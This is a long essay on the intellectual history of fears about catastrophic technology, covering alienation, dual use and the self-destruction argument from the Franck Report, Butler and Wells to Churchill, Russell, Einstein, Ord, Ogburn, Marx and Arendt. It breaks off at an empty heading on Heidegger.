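# Technological alienation and dual use in the history of thought about catastrophic technology

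## Three ideas about dangerous technology and their origins

Most of the literature on the idea that technical progress endangers humanity's survival dates from after 1945. Physicists, novelists and philosophers wrote most of it, and artificial intelligence researchers have recently added to it. Nearly all of these writers think that human power has grown faster than something that should have kept pace with it, but they disagree about what has fallen behind. Winston Churchill and Albert Einstein made familiar the view that it is wisdom. The German philosopher Günther Anders thought it was imagination, and others think it is political institutions or control over the machines.

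Alienation is a relation in which people face their own products or powers as something foreign that they do not govern or understand. Dual use is the capacity of an item or a piece of knowledge to serve both civilian and military ends, or both beneficial and harmful ones. These two ideas often appear with a bolder claim, the self-destruction argument, according to which technical progress in its ordinary course produces the means of humanity's destruction. The three ideas are distinct but easy to mistake for one. A document from the summer of 1945 contains all three and shows fairly well where they differ.

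### The Chicago physicists

On 11 June 1945, eight weeks before Hiroshima, seven scientists at the Chicago laboratory of the Manhattan Project, the American programme that built the atomic bomb, finished a secret memorandum for their government. The physicist James Franck chaired the group. *The Franck Report* (Franck, Hughes and colleagues, 1945) argued against dropping the bomb on Japan without warning. It proposed first showing the bomb to representatives of the United Nations, in a desert or on a barren island, and then trying for an international agreement.

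Their case rests on a careful form of the self-destruction argument. They considered how the United States might try to stay safe on its own and concluded that each approach would fail. Secrecy would not work because the basic science was common knowledge, and Russian physicists could repeat the American work within a few years. Nor could the United States corner the world's uranium, because the Soviet Union, with a fifth of the earth's land, very probably had large reserves of its own. Building more bombs than everyone else would not protect American cities either, since a frightened rival could hide bombs in them beforehand and set them off together. They estimated that ten tons of atomic explosive could destroy all industry and most of the population over 500 square miles or more. Science had often supplied a defence against the weapons it produced, but scientists could promise no efficient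 defence against this one.

Everyone in this story behaves normally. Physicists do research, governments look to their security, and without an agreement the nations stay on "a path which must lead to total mutual destruction". The committee meant the destruction of nations, however, not the end of the species, and its members thought that Russia and China could survive a nuclear attack.

Alienation shows in where the seven stood. They had helped to make the bomb, and all they could do about its use was to send suggestions. They asked that the decision "not be left to military tacticians alone", and a military censor reworded that very sentence. Ten days after the date of the report, the committee that advised President Truman on the bomb confirmed its view that there was no alternative to using it. Governing a thing and understanding it are different matters, and here they came apart. These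 men understood the bomb about as well as anyone alive and did not govern it, while most of mankind, as they pointed out, did not know that the danger existed. (Karl Marx, from whom much of the later use of the word alienation descends, had factory workers in mind rather than physicists.)

The Franck Report expresses the hope that if nations gave up the bomb, the same plants and stockpiles could produce power and radioactive materials for peacetime use. But this dual use also makes the bomb hard to forbid. An international board could ration uranium ore so tightly that no country had enough for weapons. That would leave enough to make radioactive elements, but not enough for nuclear power. Or the board could allow unlimited production and track every pound of uranium, but a country that broke the agreement could then quickly turn its stock into bombs. Franck and his colleagues passed on a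 suggestion to dilute the material with other isotopes so that it could still run an engine but not make a bomb. They expected that developing a process to purify it again would take two or three years.

### Why the claims need separating

Each of the three ideas can be true of a technology without the others. Dynamite is dual use because it cuts tunnels and arms soldiers, but the people who handle it know well what it does, and nobody thinks it could wipe out humanity. Alienation without destruction is just as easy to imagine, since people might live long and comfortable lives under machines they could neither understand nor switch off.

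The idea of self-destruction can apply to a technology without alienation or dual use, as with the "cobalt bomb" of the Cold War. The historian Thomas Moynihan, in an interview with the Anti-Apocalyptus newsletter, recalls talk of such a bomb, which could fatally irradiate the biosphere. It has no peaceful use, and a government could understand it perfectly, keep it under firm command, and fire it on purpose. However, the physics behind the device is highly dual-use.

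The distinction between these ideas matters because writers treat one as proof of another. A discovery's having a harmful use does not mean the harm will happen, much less that it will be total, and a technology that nobody is in charge of is not necessarily lethal.

It is also important to distinguish capability, which is what a technology enables someone to do, from control, which is the power to decide whether, when and how they do it. A capability can grow while control over it shrinks or passes to somebody else. The United States gained a capability in July 1945 with the first successful test of an atomic bomb. The president and a small circle of advisers controlled it, and Franck's committee wanted to give part of that control to an international board.

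An existential risk is a risk of human extinction or of the permanent loss of most of humanity's potential. The philosophers Nick Bostrom and Toby Ord both define it along these lines, and Hear This Idea's *Thomas Moynihan on the History of Existential Risk* gives both definitions. A nuclear war that killed half of humankind would not count if the survivors could rebuild, but a future in which many people were alive might count if they had permanently lost any say in their future.

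### How extinction became thinkable

Stories about the end of the world are very old, and the Mesopotamian flood story may be the first story anyone wrote down. But *Ripples on the Great Sea of Life* (Beard and Torres, 2024) describes human extinction as a recent invention, because the old stories always leave survivors, whether on earth, in an afterlife or in the next turn of a cosmic cycle. The modern idea is absolute (the loss is total and irreversible) and naturalistic (it happens through the laws of nature). In the newsletter interview, Moynihan calls apocalypse and extinction "false friends", like the English word "gift" and the German *Gift*, which means poison. Judgement Day reveals the purpose of history, while extinction reveals nothing and leaves the planet to continue with no one to notice.

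Beard and Torres give four reasons why the idea came so late. One is that naturalists did not believe species could die out. In the seventeenth century, John Ray saw that many fossils matched no known animal and, according to Hear This Idea, concluded that the creatures must still be living in some unexplored part of the world. The French zoologist Georges Cuvier (1769–1832) ended such explanations by showing that elephant-like bones from Siberia and North America had belonged to mammoths and mastodons.

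Moynihan traces the naturalists' reluctance to a deeper conviction that nothing of value could vanish for good. Aristotle thought that the arts and sciences had been perfected and lost infinitely many times. Around Galileo's time, people could calmly accept the destruction of whole planets because they assumed humans would reappear on another world.

Even after mammoths were known to be extinct, humans could still be thought exempt from extinction as long as they stood outside nature. Charles Darwin's *On the Origin of Species* (1859) removed that exemption by treating humanity as a product of evolution. Religion was another obstacle to the idea of human extinction because it had its own account of how humanity would end. Beard and Torres think this was the only account until the nineteenth century.

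The remaining reason is the lack of a weapon that could kill everyone. Until the second half of the twentieth century, the only mechanism scientists agreed could do so was the second law of thermodynamics, which implied a cold and lifeless universe in the immensely distant future. Physicists wondered whether a nuclear explosion might ignite the atmosphere but soon dismissed the idea. The worry about radioactive contamination lasted. In 1955, Bertrand Russell, Einstein and other prominent scientists warned in a manifesto that a war with hydrogen bombs might end the human race.

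The evidence that Beard and Torres themselves collect suggests that these were not strict conditions. Jean-Baptiste Cousin de Grainville published a novel about the last man in 1805, Lord Byron's poem "Darkness" dates from 1816 and Mary Shelley's *The Last Man* from 1826, all decades before Darwin's book. Moynihan finds people in the 1770s, when Cuvier was still a child, calculating the odds of a comet strike. Disbelief in extinct species, human exceptionalism and religion seem to explain why the idea was rare, but they did not make it impossible.

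Humanity dies of infertility in Grainville's novel and mostly of plague in Shelley's, so neither story depends on anyone building anything. A writer who fears that people will destroy themselves needs a means, or must at least expect someone to invent one. The earliest such writers knew of no such means and only expected one to be invented. Beard and Torres suggest that the first novel to mention a technological accident destroying the world may be Jules Verne's *Five Weeks in a Balloon* (1863), in which a character expects some immense boiler to blow up the earth.

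### Four early statements

Henry Adams had the same thought the year before, in a private letter. Adams, later a well-known historian, was a young man in London, where his father was the American minister during the Civil War. As American Heritage's *Henry Adams’ Prophecy* (2024) recounts, the Confederate ship *Merrimac* had just shown at Hampton Roads how far ironclads outclassed wooden warships. Adams wrote to his brother on 11 April 1862, in a letter published in *A Cycle of Adams Letters*, that within three weeks the British had found their wooden navy, their new iron ships and their costly guns all useless. He went on to a much broader prediction, that science would be the master of man before many more centuries had passed: "The engines he will have invented will be beyond his strength to control." Some day, he wrote, the human race might "commit suicide by blowing up the world".

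Adams therefore makes two of the claims, alienation as a firm belief and self-destruction as a possibility. His evidence supports neither very well. He had seen a series of weapons become obsolete, and the British were embarrassed by other people's engines, not by engines that had escaped their makers' control. He was also writing partly for fun, and in the same passage he imagines mankind cruising in space and adjusting the earth's rotation so that every zone gets its fair share of heat.

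The English writer Samuel Butler published his version, *Darwin Among the Machines*, fourteen months later as a letter to a newspaper in Christchurch, New Zealand. Butler, evidently influenced by Cuvier and Darwin, treats machinery as a new kingdom of life, descended from the lever and evolving much faster than animals do. People take the place of natural selection by keeping and improving the machines that serve them, and clocks may one day go extinct "like the earlier saurians" because watches have replaced them. Butler argues that by giving machines ever more power to regulate themselves, people are breeding their own successors, and will eventually be to machines what horses and dogs are to people.

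Nobody dies in the future Butler describes. He expects the machines to treat people kindly, because they will need people to feed them, repair them and build new ones, and he thinks humanity will probably be better off tame than wild. Beard and Torres list the letter as the first mention of a catastrophe caused by autonomous machines, but "catastrophe" fits only if losing control of one's affairs is catastrophic in itself. Butler, or the persona he adopts, writes as though it is. He calls for every machine to be destroyed, and adds that if this has become impossible, human servitude has already begun. He is describing alienation in a pure form, and he treats people's inability to stop using a technology as showing that they no longer control it.

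The machines' kindness depends on their needing us, and Butler saw that it might not last once they could reproduce without help. He never settled on one view. *Past Visions of Artificial Futures* (Taylor and Dorin, 2018) traces his thinking from a letter of 1865, which describes machines as extensions of the human body that improve the species, to the novel *Erewhon* (1872). In the novel, machines live on people as parasites and may cause the human body to waste away.

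Pierre Curie's fear was more practical. He and Marie Curie had discovered radium, and he gave their Nobel lecture in Stockholm on 6 June 1905. The lecture, *Radioactive substances, especially radium* (Curie, 1905), kept to physics, chemistry and geology until nearly the end, when he turned to radium's effects on the body. Doctors were using it to treat lupus and cancer, but anyone who carried a few centigrams of a radium salt in a pocket for some hours would feel nothing at the time, notice a redness a fortnight later, and then have a sore that hardly healed. Longer exposure could paralyse and kill. Curie said that radium might be very dangerous in criminal hands, and he wondered whether mankind was ready to profit from such knowledge. He cited the precedent of Alfred Nobel's explosives, which had done wonderful work but were also a terrible means of destruction for the "great criminals"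 who lead peoples into war.

This is almost entirely a dual-use argument. Curie locates the danger in who holds the radium, and does not suggest that its makers will lose control of it or that research leads to ruin. He agreed with Nobel in expecting more good than harm, but offered no argument for that. The self-destruction argument rests on a weakness in this comparison, which is that good and harm can be added up only while there is somebody left to benefit. A discovery could do more good than harm every year for a century and still not be worth having if it ended the species in the next.

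H. G. Wells (1914) dedicated his novel *The World Set Free* to a book on radium by the chemist Frederick Soddy and acknowledged that long passages came from it. In the novel, a professor holds up a bottle containing fourteen ounces of uranium. It has as much energy as 160 tons of coal, enough to blow the lecture hall to fragments if released in an instant or to light Edinburgh for a week if fed into machinery. A chemist named Holsten finds the way to release this energy in 1933 and feels like an imbecile who has handed a box of loaded revolvers to a nursery. He tries to tell an old schoolfellow, who breaks off to whistle for his dog. Holsten considers withholding his results until the world is readier, but decides that would be useless because within twenty years "some other man would be doing this".

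All three claims appear in Wells's novel, and he also attributes the danger to a failure of political institutions. Atomic engines make coal, oil and millions of workers worthless within a few years, governments run by lawyers have not tried to foresee any of it, and war follows. In a 1921 preface, Wells wrote that the growth of scientific knowledge had made separate sovereign states impossible, and that to keep them was to heap up disasters and "perhaps to destroy our race altogether". His version of the self-destruction argument is therefore that knowledge destroys humanity if institutions stay as they are. Franck's committee reasoned the same way thirty-one years after the novel, when it wrote that protection could come only from the political organisation of the world.

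Wells's characters meet the condition. After the war an "epidemic of sanity" breaks out among the rulers, and they give up their sovereignty at a meeting in the hills above Brissago. By 1921 Wells could compare this with the settlement of a real war, and he saw a League of Nations without the United States or Russia, making "impotent gestures" in Geneva.

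## The claim that power has outrun wisdom

In *Shall We All Commit Suicide?* (1924), an essay for *Nash's Pall Mall Magazine*, Winston Churchill rated the League of Nations no higher than Wells did but saw no other way to safety. His biographer Martin Gilbert thought the essay made more impact than anything else Churchill wrote at the time (Freeman 2010, *Churchill Asks the Perennial Question*). It is an early and full statement of the idea that human power has grown faster than human wisdom. Other writers have repeated that idea for a century but have meant quite different things by wisdom.

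### Churchill and Russell in 1924

Churchill's essay, available online in a collection of his work (Distributed Proofreaders Canada, 2023), begins with a short history of killing. For most of the past, practical limits kept people from destroying each other on a large scale. A man with a club could reach only so many victims, and large armies were hard to feed and apt to quarrel. By 1914 those limits had largely gone. Governments could borrow enough to keep whole peoples at war for years, and doctors healed the wounded and sent them back to the front. Churchill, a former Minister of Munitions, described the campaign that the Allies had prepared for 1919, with thousands of aeroplanes over German cities and a gas against which the Germans had no mask. The armistice prevented it, but the war offices kept the research. Churchill wrote that mankind had acquired the tools of its own extermination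 "without having improved appreciably in virtue or enjoying wiser guidance".

Churchill guessed well about future weapons in 1924. He imagined a bomb the size of an orange that could blast a township, and pilotless aircraft guided to their targets by radio. But he was wrong that mankind already had the means to exterminate itself, and later in the same essay he weakened the claim to ruin and an "immeasurable diminution of the human race".

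His claim that virtue has lagged is odd, because in his own history virtue adds to the killing. He says that the war gathered up the noblest virtues of individuals and added them to the destructive strength of the mass, with help from schools, churches and democratic institutions. More courage and public spirit would presumably have made the campaign of 1919 worse. That leaves guidance as the thing that has lagged, and his remedy is an institution, a stronger League.

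In "Fifty Years Hence", a later essay in the same volume, Churchill observed that the human brain had not changed in essentials for millions of years. He thought it would be better to halt discovery than to let our own apparatus master us. He did not reconcile this with the essay's opening, where he said that mankind was "moving too fast to stop" because too many people now depended on modern methods for their food.

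The philosopher Bertrand Russell (1924) proposed a mechanism by which power could outrun wisdom in *Icarus*, his reply to the biologist J. B. S. Haldane's attractive picture of what science would do for human happiness. Russell argued that an animal species in a stable environment reaches a balance between its appetites and its circumstances. Wolves need a fierce hunger because food is scarce, but dogs inherit that hunger and overeat when someone feeds them. He thought the corresponding human appetite was rivalry. Industry had suddenly given people far more opportunity to indulge it, and they would have to curb it artificially.

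Russell then explained why the appetite had become collective. Telegraphs, railways and cheap newspapers let a central authority direct millions of people, so science had strengthened the passions that groups share and weakened private ones. He considered this a change for the worse, since the strongest collective passions are hatred of other groups and rivalry with them. Birth control was his example of science strengthening a private passion instead. Frenchmen collectively wanted a populous France that could defeat her enemies, but individually they wanted small families, and they acted on the selfish wish, which did less harm.

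In *Icarus*, Russell argued that self-control and kindliness lag behind power, and he doubted that anyone could supply them. He imagined physiologists kidnapping the world's rulers on a single day and injecting them with a drug that would make them benevolent. But the physiologists would have to take the drug first, or they would prefer to win titles and fortunes by injecting recruits with a drug that would make them ferocious. The joke suggests that people who lack wisdom may also lack whatever would lead them to seek it.

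So Russell, like Churchill, turned from character to institutions. He believed that scientific civilisation could not last without a world government, that only force would establish one, and that it would be cruel at first and milder once its rulers felt safe. He thought the United States was a likely candidate to establish it. Scientific civilisation has since lasted a hundred years without a world government. Russell set no date, so this does not refute him, but it suggests that he overstated what its survival required.

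### Einstein and the manifesto

In May 1946 Albert Einstein sent a telegram to several hundred prominent Americans, according to a New York Times report that Open Culture quotes in *Albert Einstein Appears in Remarkably Colorized Video* (2023). He wrote that the atom had changed everything "save our modes of thinking" and that the world was drifting toward catastrophe. Det danske Fredsakademi, a Danish peace archive, has the text. Einstein thought people's assumptions were out of date. This diagnosis is more hopeful than Russell's, because people can correct an assumption without becoming kinder.

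Einstein had a fairly specific outdated assumption in mind, that a nation can make itself safe by being stronger than its rivals. The Emergency Committee of Atomic Scientists (1947), which he chaired, wrote in a letter that atomic power did not fit the "outmoded concept of narrow nationalisms", and that there was no secret and no defence. The Franck committee had said much the same in 1945.

*The Russell-Einstein Manifesto* (1955), which Russell wrote and Einstein endorsed shortly before he died, put the claim that power has outrun wisdom in a form that can be checked. "We have to learn to think in a new way," it says. According to the manifesto, people must stop asking what steps would give their own side military victory, because no such steps exist any longer, and ask instead how to prevent the war. Thirty years later, Ronald Reagan and Mikhail Gorbachev partly adopted this way of thinking.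 They jointly stated that a nuclear war could not be won and must never be fought, but their governments went on planning how to fight one.

### Humanity as a teenager

The astronomer Carl Sagan gave the claim its most popular image, a species in its technological adolescence. In a 1978 article he hoped that humanity might learn from another civilisation's message how to get through adolescence to maturity. *How to be a wise optimist about science and technology?* (Nielsen, 2024) quotes a passage, also from 1978, in which Sagan discusses the lack of signals from other civilisations. Some scientists took this to mean that all technical civilisations destroy themselves, and Sagan called such despair "quite premature".

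Toby Ord takes up the image in *The Precipice* (2020), comparing humanity to an adolescent whose strength is growing faster than its self-control and who likes risk too much. He dates the start of the dangerous period to the first atomic test in July 1945, and puts the chance of an existential catastrophe over the next hundred years at about one in six. By wisdom he mostly means foresight, patience and the ability to coordinate. He notes, for example, that the body overseeing the international ban on biological weapons had a yearly budget of $1.4 million, less than an average McDonald's restaurant costs to run.

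Dario Amodei, who heads the AI company Anthropic, published his version of the claim in January 2026. *The Adolescence of Technology* begins with the film of Sagan's novel *Contact*, in which an astronomer says she would ask an alien civilisation how it survived its technological adolescence without destroying itself. Amodei then writes that humanity is about to receive almost unimaginable power, and he doubts whether "our social, political, and technological systems possess the maturity to wield it". In his version, the systems that lag behind this power include the technical means of controlling AI. By the end of the essay, the outcome depends on "our character and our determination as a species", which is close to Churchill's virtue, though his practical proposals include export controls on chips and a common legal framework for AI companies.

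Amodei says humanity is about to be "handed" this power, and his own company is one of the few that could hand it over. He argues that if one company does not build powerful AI, others will do so nearly as fast. In January he considered any substantial slowing "fundamentally untenable", though by September he was calling on the industry to pace itself.

Writers from Churchill to Amodei mostly complain about people's character or thinking and then propose an institution. This makes sense if people use institutions when they cannot rely on one another's wisdom. But it means that the claim about institutions is usually the one to test.

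### Ogburn's cultural lag

In *Social Change* (1922), the American sociologist William Ogburn had already made that claim without appealing to wisdom. He divided culture into material culture, such as tools, machines and buildings, and non-material culture, such as laws, customs and beliefs. He used the term "adaptive culture" for the part of non-material culture that people adjust to material conditions. In the modern world, material culture usually changes first. Cultural lag is the delay before adaptive culture catches up, during which the two fit each other badly.

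His best example is the law on accidents at work. In workshops with hand tools, serious injuries were fairly rare, and it was tolerable that an injured man had to sue his employer and prove negligence. The employer could reply that the man had accepted the risks of the job, or that a fellow worker had caused the accident. Then factories filled with powered machinery. Injuries became common, often nobody was to blame, and many families got nothing under the old rules. American states began to pass effective workers' compensation laws, under which the employer pays regardless of fault, only around 1910, decades after the old rules had become outdated.

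In 1957, Ogburn restated his theory of cultural lag and wrote that anyone who alleges a lag must identify two things, show that they once fitted, show that one changed before the other or changed more, and show that the fit became worse. He also allowed that technology need not change first. Churchill's claim about virtue fails the second step because he never points to a time when virtue and weapons were in balance. He says that bad roads and short rations, rather than virtue, used to keep people safe.

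Ogburn applied his idea of cultural lag to the bomb in a 1946 article, "Sociology and the Atom". One adjustment he discussed was breaking up the great cities, which were easy targets. Governments instead relied on deterrence and later on treaties, so the length of the lag depends on what counts as adjustment. If it means dispersing the cities, the lag has lasted eighty years and shows no sign of ending, but it was closer to twenty if arms control counts. Sociologists have complained since the 1930s that the term "maladjustment" conceals this kind of value judgement.

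The compensation example also differs from the bomb because society survived the accidents. Thousands of workers were hurt before the law was improved, but legislators were able to learn from what had happened. Ogburn's theory describes society catching up with its technology, and by itself it gives no reason to expect destruction. The self-destruction argument depends on the further premise that the first serious accident may leave no society to learn from it.

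### Can anyone compare power with wisdom?

Power is easy to measure roughly. The Hiroshima bomb had the force of about 15,000 tons of TNT, and the largest hydrogen bomb the Soviet Union tested had more than 3,000 times as much. Wisdom has no unit, and if nobody can say how much of it there was in 1800 or is now, it is hard to see what it means for power to have outrun it.

Some of the available evidence also counts against the pessimists. Churchill thought that virtue had not improved notably over the centuries, but most countries had abolished slavery in the century before he wrote. Steven Pinker's *The Better Angels of Our Nature* (2011) collects figures showing that homicide in western Europe has fallen at least tenfold since the Middle Ages. A defender of Churchill can fairly reply that these are improvements in how people treat their neighbours, while wars are between states, but this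 reply gives up the general claim about human nature.

A better reply is that one thing can be too much for another even when the two are measured in different units. A car's speed is measured in miles per hour and a driver's reaction time in seconds, but the car can still be going too fast for the driver to stop in time. *Navigating the Anthropic CEO's Technological Adolescence*, a review by the UIC Law Library, reads Amodei's essay in this way, with humanity as a teenager who has the keys to a supercar.

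Suppose that people have always made one grave collective mistake per generation. Humanity could survive that rate of error when the worst possible mistake would destroy a city, but could not count on surviving it once the worst mistake would destroy everything. The danger would have grown without anyone becoming more foolish, and we can conclude this without measuring wisdom. People could even have become much wiser and still be in more danger than before.

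Stated like this, the claim is much easier to defend and less dramatic. It is no longer about moral decline or stagnation, but it does need evidence that grave mistakes have not become rarer as fast as they have become more harmful. The best place to look is the history of nuclear weapons.

### Did institutions fail with the bomb?

No state has used a nuclear weapon in war since August 1945. In 1963 the United States, Britain and the Soviet Union agreed to stop nuclear tests in the atmosphere, in space and under water, and the Non-Proliferation Treaty followed in 1968. John F. Kennedy said in 1963 that there might be fifteen to twenty-five nuclear powers by the 1970s, but today there are nine. South Africa built six bombs and later dismantled them. The number of warheads worldwide has fallen from about 70,000 in the mid-1980s to about 12,000. Few people who read Einstein's telegram in 1946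 would have predicted all this, and it happened without world government or any obvious improvement in human character.

Palladium's *The Lifecycle of an Apocalypse* adds that such warnings have a long record of proving wrong. The British politician Stanley Baldwin told Parliament in 1932 that the next war would wipe out European civilisation, chiefly from the air. Bombers destroyed many cities in the Second World War, but civilisation recovered. Palladium estimates that the war killed around seven per cent of Europe's population, about the same share as in the Thirty Years' War, when soldiers fought with pikes and muskets.

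A common defense of a failed warning is that people heeded it. This defense does not work for Baldwin, since the disarmament talks of the 1930s collapsed and the bombing happened anyway. It is more plausible for nuclear weapons, where fear of the bomb did help bring about the test ban. Treating all these forecasts as one series is also risky, because we can learn little about what thousands of hydrogen bombs could do from Baldwin's error about the bombers of the 1930s and 1940s.

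Defenders of the lag claim mostly reply that humanity has been lucky. In September 1983 a Soviet early-warning system reported five incoming American missiles, and the officer on duty, Stanislav Petrov, decided on little more than a hunch that it was a false alarm. Optimists say that Petrov was part of the system, so the system worked. But nobody had designed it to depend on his hunch, and another officer might have passed the warning to superiors who had only minutes to decide.

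The absence of nuclear war since 1945 is decent evidence against the highest estimates of the risk, but it barely helps to distinguish a yearly risk of 1 per cent from one ten times smaller. If the chance of nuclear war had been 5 per cent every year, the probability of getting through 81 years without one would be under 2 per cent, so the risk was probably lower than that. With a yearly chance of 1 per cent, the probability is about 44 per cent, and with 0.1 per cent it is about 92 per cent. A yearly risk of 1 per cent is still terrible, because over a century it adds up to a chance of about 63 per cent.

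Some writers discount the record altogether, arguing that people can only look back on a history they survived. The argument holds for extinction, which would leave nobody to record it, but it is much weaker for nuclear war, since most possible nuclear wars would leave many millions of survivors who would know that one had happened.

On balance, the nuclear case refutes the claim that institutions cannot adapt, but it does not show that they adapted fast enough to make people safe. In the twenty-odd years before the Non-Proliferation Treaty, the two superpowers went from a handful of bombs to tens of thousands. Adaptation can also be reversed. New START, the last treaty to limit the American and Russian long-range arsenals, expired in February 2026.

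### What growing up would mean

Calling this period humanity's adolescence implies, without argument, that humanity will probably outgrow it, since nearly all adolescents grow up. We know that about teenagers because we have seen billions of them, but nobody has seen a technical civilisation mature, which is why the astronomer in *Contact* wants to ask an alien. Teenagers also have parents and other adults to set rules and restrain them, and humanity does not.

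A teenager's judgement catches up with their strength partly because their strength stops growing. By about twenty, they are roughly as strong as they will get, and they have years to learn how to use that strength. Technology shows no sign of levelling off in that way. A defender of the comparison can answer that destruction has a limit, since once people can destroy everything, more power cannot make the worst outcome any worse. However, more power can put that outcome within reach of more people.

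Comparing humanity to a teenager also obscures who takes the risks and who bears them. A reckless teenager mostly risks his own life, but in an arms race or a laboratory accident a few people take risks on behalf of everyone else. Ord accepts that humanity is not a single agent, but he still finds it useful to ask what patience or prudence would look like in a civilisation, much as people call a company cautious without supposing that it has a mind.

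The image does not need these assumptions if growing up simply means that the risk falls. If Ord's risk of one in six per century never changed, the chance of lasting ten centuries would be about 16 per cent, and over a long enough time survival would become practically impossible. If the risk instead halved every century, the chance of surviving indefinitely would be about 70 per cent. Ord himself hopes that humanity will first bring the risk down and then build institutions that keep it low for good.

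The mathematician John von Neumann did not expect any such settled state. In a 1955 essay, which Nielsen quotes at length, he wrote that "for progress there is no cure", and that the only safety was relative and lay in a long series of small, correct decisions. He took some comfort that the human species had faced similar tests and come through them "after varying amounts of trouble". But he saw that the comparison might fail, because people in earlier centuries could absorb the effects of new technology by spreading into new territory, and by 1955 those effects had begun to cover the whole earth.

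## Alienation: being ruled by what one has made

Von Neumann's series of small, correct decisions requires people able to make them. Writers on alienation doubt that such people exist, because those who make a technology may not govern or understand it. Four accounts have shaped much of the later discussion. Karl Marx wrote about factory workers in the mid-nineteenth century, while Hannah Arendt, Martin Heidegger and Gilbert Simondon published their accounts between 1954 and 1958, when the hydrogen bomb was new. The four disagree about who is alienated, from what, why, and what would end it, so an argument for one account does not by itself support the others.

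### Marx and the owner of the product

In the *Economic and Philosophical Manuscripts of 1844*, notes he never published, Marx started from what he took to be a plain economic fact, that workers become poorer the more wealth they produce. He compared this to religion, in which he thought people keep less in themselves the more they put into God. Workers put their lives into objects that go to somebody else, who uses them as capital to employ and direct more workers. People thus come under the power of things they have made. Marcello Musto, in *Alienation Redux*, credits Marx with extending the problem of alienation from philosophy, religion and politics to material production.

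Marx described four aspects of this estrangement. Workers lose the product, which belongs to another person. They also lose their own activity, since they work under compulsion and feel at home only when they are not working. His evidence was that people shun such labour once nothing forces them to do it. Workers also lose what he called their species-being, the human capacity for free and conscious activity. Bees and beavers build what they immediately need, but people can also produce when they need nothing, and can make things beautiful. Wage labour turns this capacity into a way of staying alive. Finally, people become estranged from one another, because each sees the others from his own position as a worker.

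Marx then asked who holds the alien power. The ancient Egyptians built temples in the service of the gods, but Marx argued that neither the gods nor nature had ever been the real masters of the work. If the product does not belong to the worker, it must belong to some other person, and so "only man himself can be this alien power over man". The cause of alienation is therefore a relation of property and command between people. Marx thought that alienated labour first produced private property and that each then sustained the other. He also asked how people came to alienate their labour, but the manuscript breaks off before he properly answers. He thought higher wages would be "nothing but better payment for the slave", so his remedy was to end wage labour and private property together.

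Marx applied the idea to technology in general on 14 April 1856, at a supper in London for the staff of a radical newspaper. "In our days, everything seems pregnant with its contrary," he said in his *Speech at anniversary of the People's Paper*. He argued that machinery could shorten human labour, yet the people who worked with it were starving and overworked. New sources of wealth had become sources of want, and as mankind mastered nature, people seemed to become enslaved to other people or to their own infamy. Henry Adams's letter of six years later is a little similar, but Adams expected the engines themselves to become too strong for people to control, whereas Marx blamed an antagonism between the productive powers of the age and its social relations. Marx thought the new forces needed only "newfangled men" to master them, and that the working class was already supplying such men.

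In Marx's account, then, social relations lag, as institutions do in Ogburn's. But a better law on workplace accidents could end the lag Ogburn described, while Marx expected a revolution. Marx gave his audience little reason to think that workers would master the new forces well, except that modern industry had produced the workers too.

In *Capital* (1867), Marx mocked economists who treated any complaint about the capitalist use of machines as a complaint about the machines themselves. He compared them to Bill Sikes, the murderer in *Oliver Twist*, and imagined Sikes telling a jury that the knife was to blame for a cut throat and that abolishing knives would mean a return to barbarism. Marx wrote that machinery "considered alone" shortens working hours but lengthens them in the service of capital. He thought workers had needed time and experience to learn to distinguish machinery from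 its use by capital. English textile workers smashed power looms in the early nineteenth century. Earlier, an Italian abbé recorded that a mayor of Danzig, fearing that a new loom would cause unemployment, had its inventor secretly strangled or drowned.

Some of Marx's own evidence complicates the distinction. The engineer James Nasmyth told a government commission that he had introduced self-acting machine tools because of the engineers' strikes of 1851. They let him cut his workforce from 1,500 men to 750, and his profits rose. A machine designed to make skilled workers unnecessary will still not need their skill under a new owner. Command over workers can be part of a machine's design, so a change of ownership may not be enough to end it.

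### Arendt and processes that nobody can undo

Hannah Arendt's *The Human Condition* (1958) begins with the first artificial satellite, which the Soviet Union had launched the year before. She was struck that people's first reaction was relief at a step towards escape from their "imprisonment to the earth". People had dreamed of this for decades and science fiction had described it, so Arendt thought their wishes had been well ahead of technology, contrary to the claim that people are slow to catch up with it.

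Arendt was concerned with the loss of the world and the earth. By the world she meant the lasting things and institutions that people build and share, and by the earth the natural habitat in which they can live without machinery. She traced world alienation to the expropriation of Europe's peasants, which followed the seizure of church lands in the Reformation. The peasants lost property, by which she meant a fixed place of one's own in a common world, as distinct from wealth. Their labour then produced wealth that went back into further production, and this could continue only as long as nothing was allowed to last. She pointed to West Germany, where a boom followed the destruction of the cities. She thought the distinguishing mark of the modern age was alienation from the shared world, rather than self-alienation, as Marx had held.

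Arendt traced earth alienation to science. To measure something, people have to withdraw from it, and aeroplanes made the earth small only by taking people off its surface. Galileo's telescope began to let people view the earth as if from elsewhere in the universe. From that standpoint, physicists arrived at truths that they could prove in mathematics and use in technology but could no longer express in ordinary speech. If know-how and thought have separated permanently, Arendt wrote, people will become helpless slaves, "not so much of our machines as of our know-how". Her former husband, Günther Anders, had argued two years earlier that people's imagination could not keep up with what they made.

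Arendt thought that politics consists of talk, and that thinking about what we do is closely tied to being able to talk about it. She therefore distrusted the political judgement of scientists, because they worked in a world where speech had lost its power. This troubled her more than their building atomic weapons, or their failure to see that they would be the last people anyone consulted about using them.

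The Franck Report is a good counterexample to Arendt's worry. It used language that any politician could follow, and the government overruled it anyway. Citizens deciding about a bomb need to know what it does, which is easy to put into words even if quantum mechanics is not. Arendt's worry applies better to a technology whose effects nobody can describe.

Arendt's argument about irreversible processes is stronger. She distinguished making from action, which begins something new among other people. A carpenter can break up a bad table, but nobody can take back a betrayal or know in advance where it will lead. People can live with this because they can forgive one another for what they have done and make promises that create some certainty about what they will do. But modern science, she argued, starts processes in nature that would not otherwise occur on earth, such as the fusion that powers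 the sun, rather than only observing or imitating nature. Scientists have thereby brought the unpredictability and irreversibility of action into nature, where forgiveness and promises do not work because both require other people.

Novelty matters less here than Arendt supposed. In 1972 French scientists discovered that uranium at Oklo in Gabon had sustained nuclear fission on its own about two billion years ago. Irreversibility also varies a great deal. Nuclear tests roughly doubled the radioactive carbon in the northern hemisphere's air by the mid-1960s, but it has since fallen almost to its old level. The ozone layer is slowly recovering because governments promised in 1987 to phase out the chemicals that were destroying it, and that promise bound the manufacturers. But no treaty can speed up the decay of plutonium-239, which takes about 24,000 years to lose half its radioactivity.

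Arendt thought that alienation first affected the dispossessed and eventually everyone in the modern world. She proposed "nothing more than to think what we are doing" and offered no cure, because she believed that answers were a matter for practical politics and the agreement of many people.

### Heidegger and why the bomb was not the worst danger

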